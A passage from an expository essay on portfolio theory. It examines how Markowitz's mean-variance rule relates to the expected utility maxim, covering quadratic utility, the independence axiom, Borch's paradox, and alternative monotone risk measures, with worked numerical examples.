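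The frontier would be less useful to other people who reject expected utility, such as someone who cares above all about the worst possible outcome. Selling the earlier lottery ticket gains 1 with a 99 per cent chance and otherwise loses 99, so it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 99. A coin toss for 10 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. If these were the only two options, the coin toss would be inefficient, even though it can never lose more than 10.

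The frontier therefore helps people who reject the maxim but still want a high mean and a low variance. They may simply have that preference. But if Markowitz was recommending the frontier to them, his advice depended on there being a reason for the preference other than expected utility.

### Markowitz's later statements

In his 1976 article *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz asks whether risk and expected return adequately measure what a portfolio is worth to its owner. Many academics thought they did not, and insisted on expected utility. Markowitz replies that if mean-variance analysis is inadequate, it "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost", but that if some function of mean and variance comes close to an investor's expected utility, the investor loses little by using it to choose a portfolio. Though he attributes the demand for expected utility to academics, he defends mean-variance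 analysis by how closely it can approximate expected utility.

Markowitz gave expected utility a more prominent place in his 1990 Nobel lecture, published as *Foundations of Portfolio Theory* (1991). Johnstone and Lindley describe the lecture as an empirical comparison of mean-variance selection with a model based on expected utility, and they see it as a sign that he respected utility theory.

Two decades later, in an interview with Morningstar Advisor (2010), he was blunter. He said his "basic assumption" is that people should act under uncertainty so as to maximise expected utility, and that Savage had convinced him of it. He then asked how he could go on "peddling mean-variance analysis" with that belief. He answered, as in chapter 6, that mean-variance analysis and expected utility maximisation usually give similar results for portfolios that rarely make very large gains or losses. He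 also denied ever having justified the method by assuming that returns are normally distributed.

In his 2012 essay, Markowitz uses this belief to challenge rivals. Tsuchida, Zhou and Rachev had measured risk by expected tail loss, the average loss in the worst cases, say the worst 5 per cent. Markowitz replies that anyone who proposes another measure of risk must either give reasons for rejecting the expected utility maxim or show that the new measure approximates expected utility better than variance does. He says refuting the maxim would be hard, since so much of the modern theory of rational choice rests on it. Comparing approximations would be much easier, and he complains that proponents of other measures never do so.

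Markowitz's challenge also applies to people who use mean and variance but reject the expected utility maxim. They cannot defend variance by saying that it approximates expected utility well, because they do not accept expected utility as the standard. Defenders of expected tail loss are better placed. The score "mean minus a constant times expected tail loss" fits Yaari's 1987 theory, which has its own axioms, but the score E − kV does not. A mean-variance investor who took page 209 as permission to ignore expected utility would therefore struggle to meet the demand that Markowitz makes of his rivals.

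The essay also contains a practical argument for the frontier. Markowitz concedes that mean-variance analysis will not find the exact optimum, but says it usually takes less computer time, often needs fewer estimates, and spares the investor from working out a utility function. An investor who chooses a point on the frontier carefully can approximately maximise expected utility "even without anyone knowing his or her utility function". This is close to the idea that someone can use the frontier without accepting the maxim, but Markowitz is writing about an investor who has a utility function but does not know what it is. If someone's preferences fit no utility function, there is no expected utility to approximate.

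He keeps the same condition in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014). He explains when people should use mean-variance analysis in practice, but only for readers who believe that the expected utility maxim should guide choice, and he includes himself among them ("as does the author"). For these readers, the test is whether a careful choice from the frontier will approximately maximise expected utility for many different risk-averse utility functions.

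Also in 2014, Markowitz and Kenneth Blay published the first volume of *Risk–Return Analysis*, which moves the axioms from the back to the front. Its opening chapter, *The Expected Utility Maxim*, calls the axioms "urgent" because they bear on disputes about when to use mean-variance analysis and what to use when it does not apply. The book centers on a rational decision maker who makes no mistakes in arithmetic or logic. According to the statistician Lisa Goldberg's *Book Review* (2014) for Enterprising Investor, Markowitz holds that this figure's tendencies, not those of real people, should determine the goals of investment. In 1952 he had written of what the investor "does (or should)" do, but by 2014 he was defending the rule as advice, and a finding that real investors violate the maxim would not count against it.

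### Quiggin's criticism and Markowitz's reply

By contrast, the economist John Quiggin wrote in 1998 that expected utility at first faced strong competition from mean-variance analysis, and he gave Markowitz's 1959 book as the example. Quiggin, who had proposed his own alternative to expected utility in 1982, added that the logical foundations of mean-variance analysis were "far more dubious" than those of expected utility theory.

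In *Risk–Return Analysis*, Markowitz replies that Quiggin need only have looked at the table of contents of the 1959 book to see that the premises Markowitz offered for mean-variance analysis are "identical" to those of utility analysis. Goldberg, who quotes the exchange, has some sympathy for Quiggin and cites an estimate that only a fifth of people who cite a work have read it.

Quiggin treats the mean-variance rule, like the expected utility maxim, as an account of how a rational person ranks gambles. Such a rule needs its own axioms, and Markowitz had not supplied any. Markowitz instead treats the rule as an easy way to approximate the maxim's answer, so it needs no axioms of its own.

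Quiggin's description does fit much of what others have done with the method. Johnstone and Lindley call mean-variance and expected utility "competing conceptual frameworks", and report that teachers and textbook writers commonly draw any sensible-looking indifference curves over mean and variance without deriving them from a utility function. Anyone who does this is treating mean and variance as the basis of preference. But Quiggin's description fits Part IV poorly, and Markowitz's reply is fair on that point.

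"Identical" is still too strong, because the axioms alone do not lead to a mean-variance rule. Markowitz also needs returns that are not too spread out and utility functions that are not too oddly shaped. The carpenter who wants a workshop satisfies every axiom but would still do badly by following a mean-variance rule.

The reply is also in tension with page 209. If the two rules share their premises, a reader who rejects one of the axioms, such as independence, can accept neither the argument for expected utility nor Part IV's argument for mean and variance. Markowitz could consistently hold both positions if he meant page 209 only as a point of logic. If he meant that the mean-variance rule can be right even where the maxim is wrong, he needs support from outside Part IV, such as the reasons he gave in 1952.

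## Quadratic utility and the independence axiom

Whether anyone can follow both rules at once depends on the independence axiom. A person who scores every gamble by E − kV satisfies the other three axioms. The scores put all gambles in a single order, which gives completeness and transitivity, and the score of a probability mixture changes smoothly with the probability, which gives continuity. Independence is the difficulty, because the variance of a coin flip between two gambles need not equal the average of their variances.

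### The variance of a probability mixture

Suppose a probability mixture yields gamble 1 with probability α and gamble 2 otherwise. Its mean is αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂. The earlier formula for its variance follows from the average squared payoff, E[x²]. Multiplying out the definition of variance gives σ² = E[x²] − μ², so for any gamble E[x²] = μ² + σ². Mixing changes the chances of the payoffs and leaves the payoffs alone, so the average squared payoff of the mixture is simply a weighted average:

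E[x²] = α(μ₁² + σ₁²) + (1 − α)(μ₂² + σ₂²).

Subtracting the square of the mixture's mean and collecting terms gives

σ² = ασ₁² + (1 − α)σ₂² + α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The last term adds variance whenever the means differ. Expected utility has no such term, since the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the two expected utilities.

Take the score μ − 0.02σ². A sure 12 scores 12. An even chance of 0 or 40 has a mean of 20 and a variance of 400, so it also scores 20 − 8 = 12. If a coin flip decides between them, the mean is 16 and the variance is

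½ × 0 + ½ × 400 + ¼ × 8² = 216,

so the score is 16 − 4.32 = 11.68. As with the earlier score E − 0.01V, the person would pay to avoid having a coin choose between two equally good options. The loss of 0.32 is the extra 16 of variance multiplied by 0.02.

Adding 0.50 to both payoffs of the gamble turns this into a reversal of preference. The gamble now pays 0.50 or 40.50 and scores 12.5, so the person prefers it to the sure 12. Now suppose the person faces a coin toss in which tails brings 12, and must decide in advance whether heads will bring the gamble or also 12. Choosing the gamble gives a mean of 16.25 and a variance of about 218, which scores 11.89. Choosing 12 both ways scores 12, so the person chooses that. But if the coin then lands heads, the person would pay up to 0.50 to swap the sure 12 for the gamble.

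A defender of the score can answer that the coin adds a real risk. Before the toss, the person does not know whether the mean payoff will be 12 or about 20, and someone who dislikes variance will dislike that too. A critic can reply that this uncertainty ends when the coin lands, so a plan the person will want to abandon after heads is flawed. The person could stick to the plan, but only by ignoring their own score at that moment.

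The extra term disappears when the means are equal, so a mean-variance ranking can respect independence among gambles with the same mean. Nakamura (2015), in *Mean-Variance Utility*, uses this to build axioms for mean-variance preferences, keeping the standard independence axiom only for gambles with the same mean. Another axiom requires that a gamble around a given level of wealth be exactly as good as its mirror image, as with buying and selling the earlier lottery ticket.

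### Expected quadratic utility

According to McCulloch (2008), in *Mean-Scale Indifference Curves*, James Tobin proposed a way to make expected utility depend only on mean and variance for gambles of any shape with a finite variance. It is to assume that utility is quadratic, as in

u(x) = 2ax − x², with a greater than zero.

This function rises until x = a and falls afterwards. Averaging it gives

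E[u(x)] = 2aE[x] − E[x²] = 2aμ − (μ² + σ²).

A person with quadratic utility obeys the independence axiom, as every expected utility maximiser does, and needs to know only the mean and variance of each gamble.

The formula is easier to picture in the form

E[u(x)] = a² − [(μ − a)² + σ²].

The expression in square brackets is the average squared distance of the payoff from a. Someone with quadratic utility therefore treats a as a target and dislikes overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount.

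On a graph with the standard deviation σ on the horizontal axis and the mean μ on the vertical axis, the indifference curves are circles centered on the vertical axis at height a. Smaller circles have higher expected utility. Only the right half of each circle matters, since σ can't be negative, and for gambles with a mean below a, only the lower right quarter does.

Gambles with the same variance-penalized score μ − kσ² instead lie on a parabola, μ = constant + kσ². Collins and Gbur (1991) point out in *Quadratic Utility and Linear Mean-Variance* that the common claim that quadratic utility leads to a linear score of this kind is false in general. The difference is the term −μ² in the expected quadratic utility, which doesn't affect comparisons between gambles with equal means but exactly offsets the extra variance from mixing gambles with different means.

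### Why no other utility function works

Quadratic utility is also the only kind that lets someone rank all gambles by mean and variance and still follow the expected utility maxim. One proof uses the earlier point that a probability mixture of two equally good gambles is as good as either. Johnstone and Lindley call this Buridan's axiom, after the fable of the ass that starved between two equally good bales of hay. It follows from independence. If A and B are equally good, mixing A with B must be as good as mixing B with B, which is B.

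Suppose a person ranks gambles by mean and variance, and again finds a sure 12 as good as an even chance of 0 or 40. The sure 12 has a mean of 12 and an average squared payoff of 144. The gamble has a mean of 20 and an average squared payoff of 800. Mixing averages both numbers, so among the mixtures the average squared payoff rises by 656 as the mean rises by 8, or by 82 for each unit of mean. All the mixtures therefore satisfy

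E[x²] = 82μ − 840.

Replacing E[x²] with μ² + σ² and completing the square gives

σ² + (μ − 41)² = 29².

By Buridan's axiom, all these mixtures are as good as the sure 12. Since the person looks only at mean and variance, so is every other gamble with the same mean and variance as one of them. The indifference curve is thus part of a circle with radius 29 around a mean of 41. The coin flip between the sure 12 and the gamble, with a mean of 16 and a variance of 216, lies on the circle. Under the score μ − 0.02σ², a gamble with that variance would need a mean of 16.32 to be as good as 12. In general, Johnstone and Lindley show that if a sure μ₀ is as good as a gamble with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², the radius is

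ρ = ½[σ₁²/(μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ − μ₀)],

and the centre lies at μ₀ + ρ.

The full independence axiom gives all of a person's circles the same centre. Suppose the sure 12 and the gamble are each mixed, at the same probability, with the same third gamble. The differences between the two in mean and in average squared payoff shrink in the same proportion, so the difference in average squared payoff is still 82 times the difference in mean. Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good, so they must lie on a circle centred on 41. Mixing in third gambles that are better or worse than 12 gives points on the other circles. The person therefore ranks gambles by 82μ − (μ² + σ²), which is the expected value of the quadratic utility function u(x) = 82x − x².

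The theorem doesn't depend on probability mixtures, so it isn't undermined if investors rarely buy them. Johnstone and Lindley acknowledge that no stock market sells explicit mixtures of different shares, but in 2011 they published an elementary proof that doesn't use Buridan's axiom.

It is also possible to prove the theorem by comparing ordinary gambles. One pays 60 with a chance of 25 per cent and 20 otherwise. Another pays 40 with a chance of 75 per cent and nothing otherwise. Both have a mean of 30 and a variance of 300, so every mean-variance rule ranks them equally. If the person also maximises expected utility, then

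¼u(60) + ¾u(20) = ¾u(40) + ¼u(0),

or u(60) = 3u(40) − 3u(20) + u(0).

Three utilities thus determine a fourth. Adding 20 to every payoff gives another pair of gambles with equal mean and variance, which determines u(80), and so on. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(20) = 36 and u(40) = 64. The rest of the table follows:

| Amount | Utility | Gain from the last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 20 | 36 | 36 |
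| 40 | 64 | 28 |
| 60 | 84 | 20 |
| 80 | 96 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 120 | 96 | −4 |

These are the values of (200x − x²)/100, a quadratic that peaks at 100. Other starting values would give another quadratic. Repeating the argument with payoffs 10 apart, then 5 apart, and so on gives the utilities of the amounts in between. The finer values also lie on a quadratic, which must be the same one because the two agree at three or more points. If utility has no jumps, it is quadratic everywhere.

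### Satiation and rising risk aversion

In the table, each further 20 adds 8 less utility than the one before, so the gain must eventually turn negative. With logarithmic utility, the gains always stay positive because they shrink by smaller and smaller amounts. A person with quadratic utility would refuse free money above a, the point of satiation.

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so the only number left to choose is a, the wealth at which quadratic utility peaks. But a also determines how much the person dislikes risk, so we can't put the peak far enough away that it never matters without making the person much less averse to risk. Bernoulli's man with 100 ducats finds an even chance of winning or losing 50 as bad as losing a little over 13. Quadratic utility gives the same answer if a is about 187, but then he would turn down a gift that raised his wealth from 100 to 280. If a is 1,000,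 he would accept the gift, but the bet would be only as bad as losing 1.4 ducats.

Wippern used the Sharpe-Lintner model, a theory of market prices built on mean-variance choice, to estimate how close the peak is for actual investors. *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory* (1974) reports that returns as little as 1.3 standard deviations above the expected return would have negative marginal utility, so investors would rather earn less. If returns followed a bell curve, about one in ten would be that high. Wippern concluded that the market model, or the mean-variance theory behind it, has "inconsistent and implausible properties". This counts against mean-variance theory only if the theory needs quadratic utility, which it does when it must agree with expected utility for gambles of every shape.

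McCulloch says the peak need not be a big problem if most of the probability lies below it. That is reasonable if a good approximation is enough, but exact agreement with a preference for more money requires that no possible payoff exceed a. Textbooks often ask only that the *mean* be below a, because expected quadratic utility then rises with the mean. Johnstone and Lindley show that this condition is too weak. Suppose a = 100. The earlier gamble B, which pays 20 on heads and 120 on tails, has a mean of 70, but 120 has the same utility as 80. B therefore has the same expected utility as a coin toss that pays 20 on heads and 80 on tails, even though B pays 40 more on tails. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used pairs of gambles like this to attack mean-variance indifference curves.

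Johnstone and Lindley draw this case as a graph with the heads payoff on one axis and the tails payoff on the other. Equally good coin tosses lie on circles around the point where both payoffs equal a. Where only one payoff exceeds a, a move along the circle can raise both payoffs without making the person better off. Requiring a mean below a excludes only some of these cases. The problem cannot be seen from the axioms about mean and standard deviation, since they do not refer to individual payoffs.

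McCulloch thinks the more serious defect is that absolute risk aversion rises with wealth. Its usual measure, due to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is −u″(x)/u′(x), or how sharply the utility curve bends relative to its slope. For quadratic utility it equals 1/(a − x), which grows without limit as x approaches a. With a = 100, a person who owns 20 finds a fair bet to win or lose 10 as bad as a certain loss of 0.62, and a person who owns 80 finds it as bad as a certain loss of 2.36. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

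This has odd results for investment. Suppose that cash earns nothing and a risky asset earns 5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If an investor with wealth w puts y into the risky asset, minimising the average squared distance from a gives

y = 0.05(a − w)/(0.05² + 0.2²), or about 1.18(a − w).

With a = 100, an investor who owns 60 puts 47 into the risky asset, one who owns 80 puts in 24, and one who owns 90 puts in 12. Investors with logarithmic utility would put in the same fraction of their wealth, whatever their wealth. *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory* says that taking less risk as one gets richer contradicts everyday experience, and McCulloch considers this behavior implausible enough to make quadratic utility "highly unsatisfactory for most purposes".

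### The four possible cases

Two rules are logically independent if a person can follow both, neither, or either one without the other. The two gambles with a mean of 30 and a variance of 300 help separate these cases. The table shows what each gamble is worth under four ways of choosing.

| How the person chooses | 60 or 20 (mostly 20) | 40 or 0 (mostly 40) | Expected utility? | Mean and variance only? |
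|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, with savings of 100 | 28.9 | 28.7 | Yes | No |
| Variance penalty, μ − 0.02σ² | 24 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Quadratic utility, with a = 100 | 27.9 | 27.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst possible payoff | 20 | 0 | No | No |

Logarithmic utility separates two gambles with the same mean and variance, and the variance penalty breaks independence. Quadratic utility passes both tests.

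Someone who looks only at the worst payoff ignores mean and variance, but does not maximise expected utility either, because the rule violates the continuity axiom. The rule ranks a sure 12 between a sure 0 and a sure 40, so continuity requires that some chance of 40, with 0 otherwise, be exactly as good as a sure 12. But unless the 40 is certain, the worst payoff is 0, so a 99.9 per cent chance of 40 is no better than a 1 per cent chance, and both are worse than a sure 12.

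All four combinations are therefore possible, so as a point of logic neither rule implies the other, and neither rules the other out.

### If a higher mean must always be better

A person with quadratic utility can maximize expected utility while caring only about mean and variance, but only because this condition doesn't specify which means the person prefers. Markowitz's rule also requires preferring a higher mean at the same variance and a lower variance at the same mean. Nobody can follow that rule for all gambles and also maximize expected utility.

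An expected utility maximiser who ranks all gambles by mean and variance must have a utility function of the form bx + cx². If c is negative, utility peaks at some amount a, so receiving a + 1 for certain is worse than receiving a for certain, even though its mean is higher and both variances are zero. If c is positive, the person prefers more variance to less. If c is zero, variance makes no difference and the person maximises expected money, the rule Markowitz rejected in 1952.

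Johnstone and Lindley reach a similar result without starting from a utility function. They suppose that the merit of a gamble depends on its mean and standard deviation, changes without jumps, and always rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation. They also suppose that a high enough mean can make up for any risk. These conditions conflict with Buridan's axiom, though they seem mild.

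The person who finds a sure 12 as good as an even chance of 0 or 40 shows why. Their indifference curve through the sure 12 is a circle with a radius of 29, and at a standard deviation of 20 it passes through a mean of 20. If a gamble with a standard deviation of 30 has a mean just high enough to make it as good as the sure 12, its mixtures with the sure 12 lie on another circle. That circle needs a radius of at least 30 to reach a standard deviation of 30, so at a standard deviation of 20 it passes through a mean of 19.64 or less. Two gambles with the same standard deviation but different means would then both be as good as the sure 12, which contradicts the condition that a higher mean is always better.

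Such a person can keep Buridan's axiom only by holding that no mean is high enough to make up for a standard deviation above 29. They would then have to prefer a sure 12 to a coin toss between 1,000,000 and 1,000,100, which has a standard deviation of 50.

If higher means and lower variances must always be better, the mean-variance rule is no longer independent of the expected utility maxim. Nobody can apply such a rule to every gamble and also accept the maxim. The two can still give the same rankings on a limited set of gambles. We could admit only gambles of certain shapes, such as those with normally distributed returns, or keep quadratic utility and exclude every gamble that might pay more than a. Johnstone and Lindley find the second restriction particularly bothersome, because a possible high payoff is often what makes a gamble worth analysing.

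## Borch's paradox and the preference for more money

Giving up the independence axiom removes the worry that Markowitz's rule conflicts with expected utility, but the rule has the simpler problem that it can reject a free chance to win money. Suppose an investor is offered a free lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so under the score μ − 0.02σ² it gets 1 − 1.98 = −0.98. Having no ticket scores 0, so an investor who follows the score will turn the ticket down, even though taking it can't lose them money.

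Once the prize is large enough, increasing it lowers the score, because the mean grows in proportion to the prize but the variance grows with its square. A 1 per cent chance of 25 scores about 0.13, a 1 per cent chance of 50 scores almost exactly 0, and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 scores −188.

The same thing happens with any gamble that has a high enough payoff. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p, and we raise that payoff by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance changes by about 2p(x − μ)ε, so the score μ − kσ² changes by

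pε[1 − 2k(x − μ)].

Adding money to a payoff x lowers the score if x is more than 1/(2k) above the mean. With k = 0.02, the limit is 25 above the mean.

Having the ticket first-order stochastically dominates having no ticket. It even dominates statewise, since it pays at least as much whichever number comes up, and more if the ticket wins.

### Borch's two lotteries

In 1969 Karl Borch generalized from such cases, arguing that nobody can draw mean-variance indifference curves. He had already considered whether a function of mean and variance could represent a person's attitude to gambles, and what shape it might have, in *A Note on Utility and Attitudes to Risk* (1963).

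Johnstone and Lindley illustrate Borch's argument with a person who claims to be indifferent between any gamble with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and any gamble with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Suppose the same coin toss decides two lotteries. The small one pays 25 on heads and loses 5 on tails, and the large one pays 45 on heads and loses 5 on tails. The lotteries have the means and variances the person named, so the person should be indifferent between them. But the large lottery pays 20 more on heads and loses the same amount on tails, so nobody who prefers more money can be indifferent.

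Borch gave formulas for constructing such a pair from almost any two combinations of mean and variance, without explaining where they came from. A graph makes them easier to follow. A lottery that pays y with probability p and x otherwise has

mean = x + p(y − x) and standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × (y − x), if y is greater than x.

If x and p stay the same and y rises, the standard deviation and the mean's distance from x grow in proportion. These lotteries therefore lie on a straight line on a graph with the standard deviation on the horizontal axis and the mean on the vertical axis. The line starts at height x and has a slope of √(p/(1 − p)).

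We can also start from the line. An investor who dislikes risk needs a higher mean to accept more of it, so the investor's indifference curves slope upwards. A straight line through two points on such a curve meets the vertical axis at x, and its slope s gives p = s²/(1 + s²). The two points then correspond to lotteries with the same x and p, and the higher point has the larger prize. In the example, the mean and the standard deviation both rise by 10 from the small lottery to the large one, so the slope is 1 and p is ½. The line meets the axis at −5.

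The variance penalty fails this test too. An investor who scores lotteries by μ − 0.02σ² is indifferent between a sure 12 and a lottery that pays 70 with a chance of 4 in 29, or about 14 per cent, and 12 otherwise. The lottery has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, so its score is 20 − 0.02 × 400 = 12, the same as that of a sure 12, although it never pays less than 12 and sometimes pays 70.

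Borch inferred that two gambles can be equally good only if they have the same mean and the same variance, so every indifference curve would be a single point. One mean-variance ranking that fits this description always puts the higher mean first and uses the variance only to break ties. An investor with this ranking never prefers a dominated gamble, because the dominating gamble has a higher mean, but also never gives up any expected return for safety. This is practically the rule of maximising expected return, which Markowitz rejected at the start of his 1952 article.

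Borch wrote in 1974 that he would go on teaching mean-variance analysis but would warn students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Four years later he remarked that such warnings would probably not have much effect.

### Removing the dominated options first

Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat replied in 1969 that Borch had misunderstood what an indifference curve requires. If a risk-averse person finds two gambles equally good and one has a higher mean, it must also have a higher standard deviation. The reverse does not hold, since a gamble can have a higher mean and a higher standard deviation and still be clearly better. Levy and Sarnat proposed that investors first discard every option that another first-order stochastically dominates, then compare the rest by mean and variance. The first step eliminates the small lottery in Borch's example.

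Johnstone and Lindley see no possible argument against the dominance test, and they quote a referee who called it "normatively desirable and descriptively accurate". The problem arises when the test is combined with a mean-variance score. The test makes the investor accept the free ticket, which has a 1 per cent chance of winning 100. But if the ticket costs one cent, it no longer dominates having no ticket, because the buyer will probably lose the cent. Both options then pass the test, the ticket scores −0.99, and the investor refuses it. The combined rule doesn't really escape the problem, because an investor who follows it takes the ticket for nothing but won't pay a cent for it.

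The two steps can also conflict. Suppose the investor must choose among the free ticket, doing nothing, and a fair coin toss to win or lose 4. The toss scores −0.32. The ticket dominates doing nothing, so the investor rules out doing nothing. The toss scores better than the ticket, so the investor takes it, even though it scores worse than doing nothing. Compared in pairs, the options form a cycle: the ticket beats doing nothing, doing nothing beats the toss, and the toss beats the ticket. This violates transitivity, one of the axioms that the variance penalty satisfied without the dominance test.

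### Baron's reply, and how much Borch proved

David Baron answered Borch in 1977 by asking what utility function could make the two lotteries equally good. A person who follows the expected utility maxim and looks only at mean and variance must have a quadratic utility function. The lotteries differ only on heads, where the small one pays 25 and the large one pays 45, so they are equally good only if 25 and 45 have the same utility. A quadratic function that gives them the same utility must peak halfway between them, at 35. The payoff of 45 is therefore past the peak, where more money makes the person worse off.

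The same holds for every pair Borch can construct. The person who finds a sure 12 as good as the lottery with a prize of 70 must have a utility function that peaks at 41, halfway between 12 and 70. Baron concluded that Borch had found the familiar defect of quadratic utility. If we exclude gambles that might pay more than the peak amount, the counterexamples disappear and the indifference curves make sense. Baron also defended mean-variance choice among normally distributed returns, which does not require quadratic utility.

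Baron's first reply helps only people who accept expected utility. Someone who rejects independence and scores gambles by μ − 0.02σ² has no utility function, so there is no fixed peak to stay below. Raising a payoff lowers this person's score once the payoff is more than 25 above the gamble's mean, so the threshold changes with the mean.

Johnstone and Lindley conclude that Borch proved less than he claimed. His lotteries show that a person can't reasonably be indifferent between *all* pairs of gambles with two given combinations of mean and variance. Some pairs may still be equally good. For example, a gamble that pays 26.25 with a chance of 16 in 17 and otherwise loses 80 has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, the same as the large lottery. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 86.50 would value both this gamble and the small lottery at about 8.80.

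This is a fair correction to Borch's wording, but a single pair of his lotteries still refutes any rule meant to rank every gamble by mean and variance alone. Such a rule must treat all gambles with the same mean and variance alike.

James Tobin, who had used mean and variance in his theory of the demand for money, published a comment in the same issue of the journal on Borch's article and one by Martin Feldstein on the limits of the method. He objected on practical grounds that a businessman would not be amused to hear that "he should consult his utility and his subjective probabilities and then maximize". That is a reasonable complaint about expected utility as advice, but it doesn't answer Borch, whose example involves no utility function. Mean-variance analysis can also lead to bad advice, such as refusing a free lottery ticket. According to a biography of Borch that Johnstone and Lindley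 quote, Tobin had been planning to build mean-variance analysis into macroeconomic models and had funding in place for a national institute, but seems to have dropped the project after the two articles appeared.

### Other measures of risk

Several economists have kept Markowitz's idea of weighing return against risk but tried to change how risk is measured. William Baumol made an early attempt in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection* (1963). He argued that an investment with a high standard deviation may still be fairly safe if its mean is high enough. He therefore replaced the standard deviation with an expected floor, μ − Kσ, where K is a constant, and looked for portfolios with a high mean and a high floor.

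Suppose one portfolio has a mean return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Both can be efficient in Markowitz's sense, because the first has less variance. If K = 2, their floors (the mean minus K standard deviations) are 1 and 10 per cent. The second portfolio has a higher mean and a higher floor, so Baumol's criterion eliminates the first. His efficient portfolios are always a subset of Markowitz's.

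Baumol's criterion eliminates some dominated options, but which ones depends on K. Borch's small lottery has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and the large one has 20 and 25. If K = 1, both floors (the mean minus K standard deviations) are −5, and the small lottery is eliminated because its mean is lower. If K = 2, the floors are −20 and −30, and the small lottery remains efficient. The free ticket has a standard deviation of 9.95, so with K = 1 its floor is −8.95, even though it can't pay less than 0. Having no ticket remains efficient unless K is about 0.1 or less.

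Another option is to penalise only results below the mean, as Markowitz's semivariance does, so that a large prize no longer counts as a risk in itself. But *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) points out that the mean minus a multiple of this semivariance still violates monotonicity, the requirement that a gamble should not become worse when its payoffs rise. A larger prize raises the mean, so winning nothing falls further below it. With a penalty of 0.02 times the semivariance, the free ticket scores a sensible 0.98. If the prize is 10,000, however, the mean is 100, the semivariance is 9,900, and the score is −98. Measuring the shortfall from a fixed amount avoids this, because raising a payoff doesn't change that amount.

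Blavatskyy (2010), in *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, uses the average shortfall below the mean, without squaring it. He also applies the idea to utilities instead of money, so that a gamble scores

expected utility − ρ × (average shortfall of utility below its expected value),

where ρ is a constant between −1 and 1. To see why this works, let utility equal money. If a payoff with probability p rises by ε, the mean rises by pε. No shortfall can grow by more than the mean has risen, so the average shortfall grows by at most pε as well. Since ρ is at most 1, the score can't fall. The free ticket has an average shortfall of 0.99, so with ρ = ½ it is worth about 0.5, and even with ρ = 1 it is worth 0.01. Blavatskyy's formula also accommodates the Allais paradox, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

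### Capping the payoffs

In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (2004), Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues stay closer to Markowitz. They keep the score μ − kσ² for every gamble in which no payoff is more than 1/(2k) above the mean, because extra money always raises the score of such gambles. For any other gamble, they cap the high payoffs at the largest amount that meets this condition and score the capped gamble. They show that no other monotone rule that matches Markowitz's score on the first group of gambles is closer to it on the rest.

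For the free ticket with k = 0.02, the cap is about 25.25. The capped ticket has a 1 per cent chance of paying 25.25, so its mean is about 0.25, and the winning payoff is exactly 25 above the mean. The capped ticket scores about 0.13, so the investor accepts it.

Maccheroni and colleagues also use examples to show how the original score affects a portfolio. An investor can divide money between a riskless asset that returns 1 for every 1 invested and a risky asset that returns between 0.97 and 1.05. They raise the best return, which has a probability of 10 per cent, step by step and leave the others unchanged. With k = 5, the investor puts the following shares of wealth into the risky asset under the two rules. A share above 100 per cent means borrowing at the riskless rate.

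| Best result of the risky asset | Share under the variance penalty | Share under the monotone rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 208% | 208% |
| 1.10 | 136% | 184% |
| 1.20 | 67% | 184% |
| 1.50 | 25% | 184% |
| 3.00 | 6% | 184% |

Reducing the share can be reasonable when the best result rises from 1.05 to 1.10, because the investor can give up some of the extra gain to lose less in bad states. The monotone rule also gives a slightly smaller share. But under the variance penalty, the holding keeps shrinking towards zero as the asset gets better.

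Such extreme assets are rare in ordinary portfolios. In the earlier two-asset example, an investor with k = 0.02 did best with 40 per cent in the riskier asset, for a mean return of 7.6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10. Extra return lowers this investor's score only in years when the portfolio already returns more than 32.6 per cent, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If returns followed a bell curve, about six years in a thousand would be that good.

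### Throwing money away

The monotone rule can also be interpreted as letting investors give away part of their winnings. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) describes an investor who sets aside a nonnegative amount, which may depend on the outcome, so that the remainder has the highest possible mean-variance score. Someone who wins 100 with the free ticket could give 74.75 to a stranger and keep 25.25. Since an investor can always do this, a gamble should be worth at least as much as what is left after the best such gift.

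They also show that the problem does not depend on how strongly the investor dislikes variance. One position pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, and another pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. Both cost nothing, and the investor can take any multiple of either. A mean-variance investor should choose the position with the higher Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation), because some multiple of it gives a higher mean for any given risk. The ratio is about 0.811 for the first position and 0.802 for the second, so every mean-variance investor chooses the first, even though the second never pays less. If the investor takes the second position and gives away 0.9 when it pays 2.4, the ratio rises to about 0.816, which is higher than for either original position.

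Capping has its own drawback. All prizes above the cap count the same, so a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of a million dollars also scores 0.13. Adding a sure amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the score, so a gamble's score is the most the investor would pay for it. This investor would therefore not pay 14 cents for the ticket.

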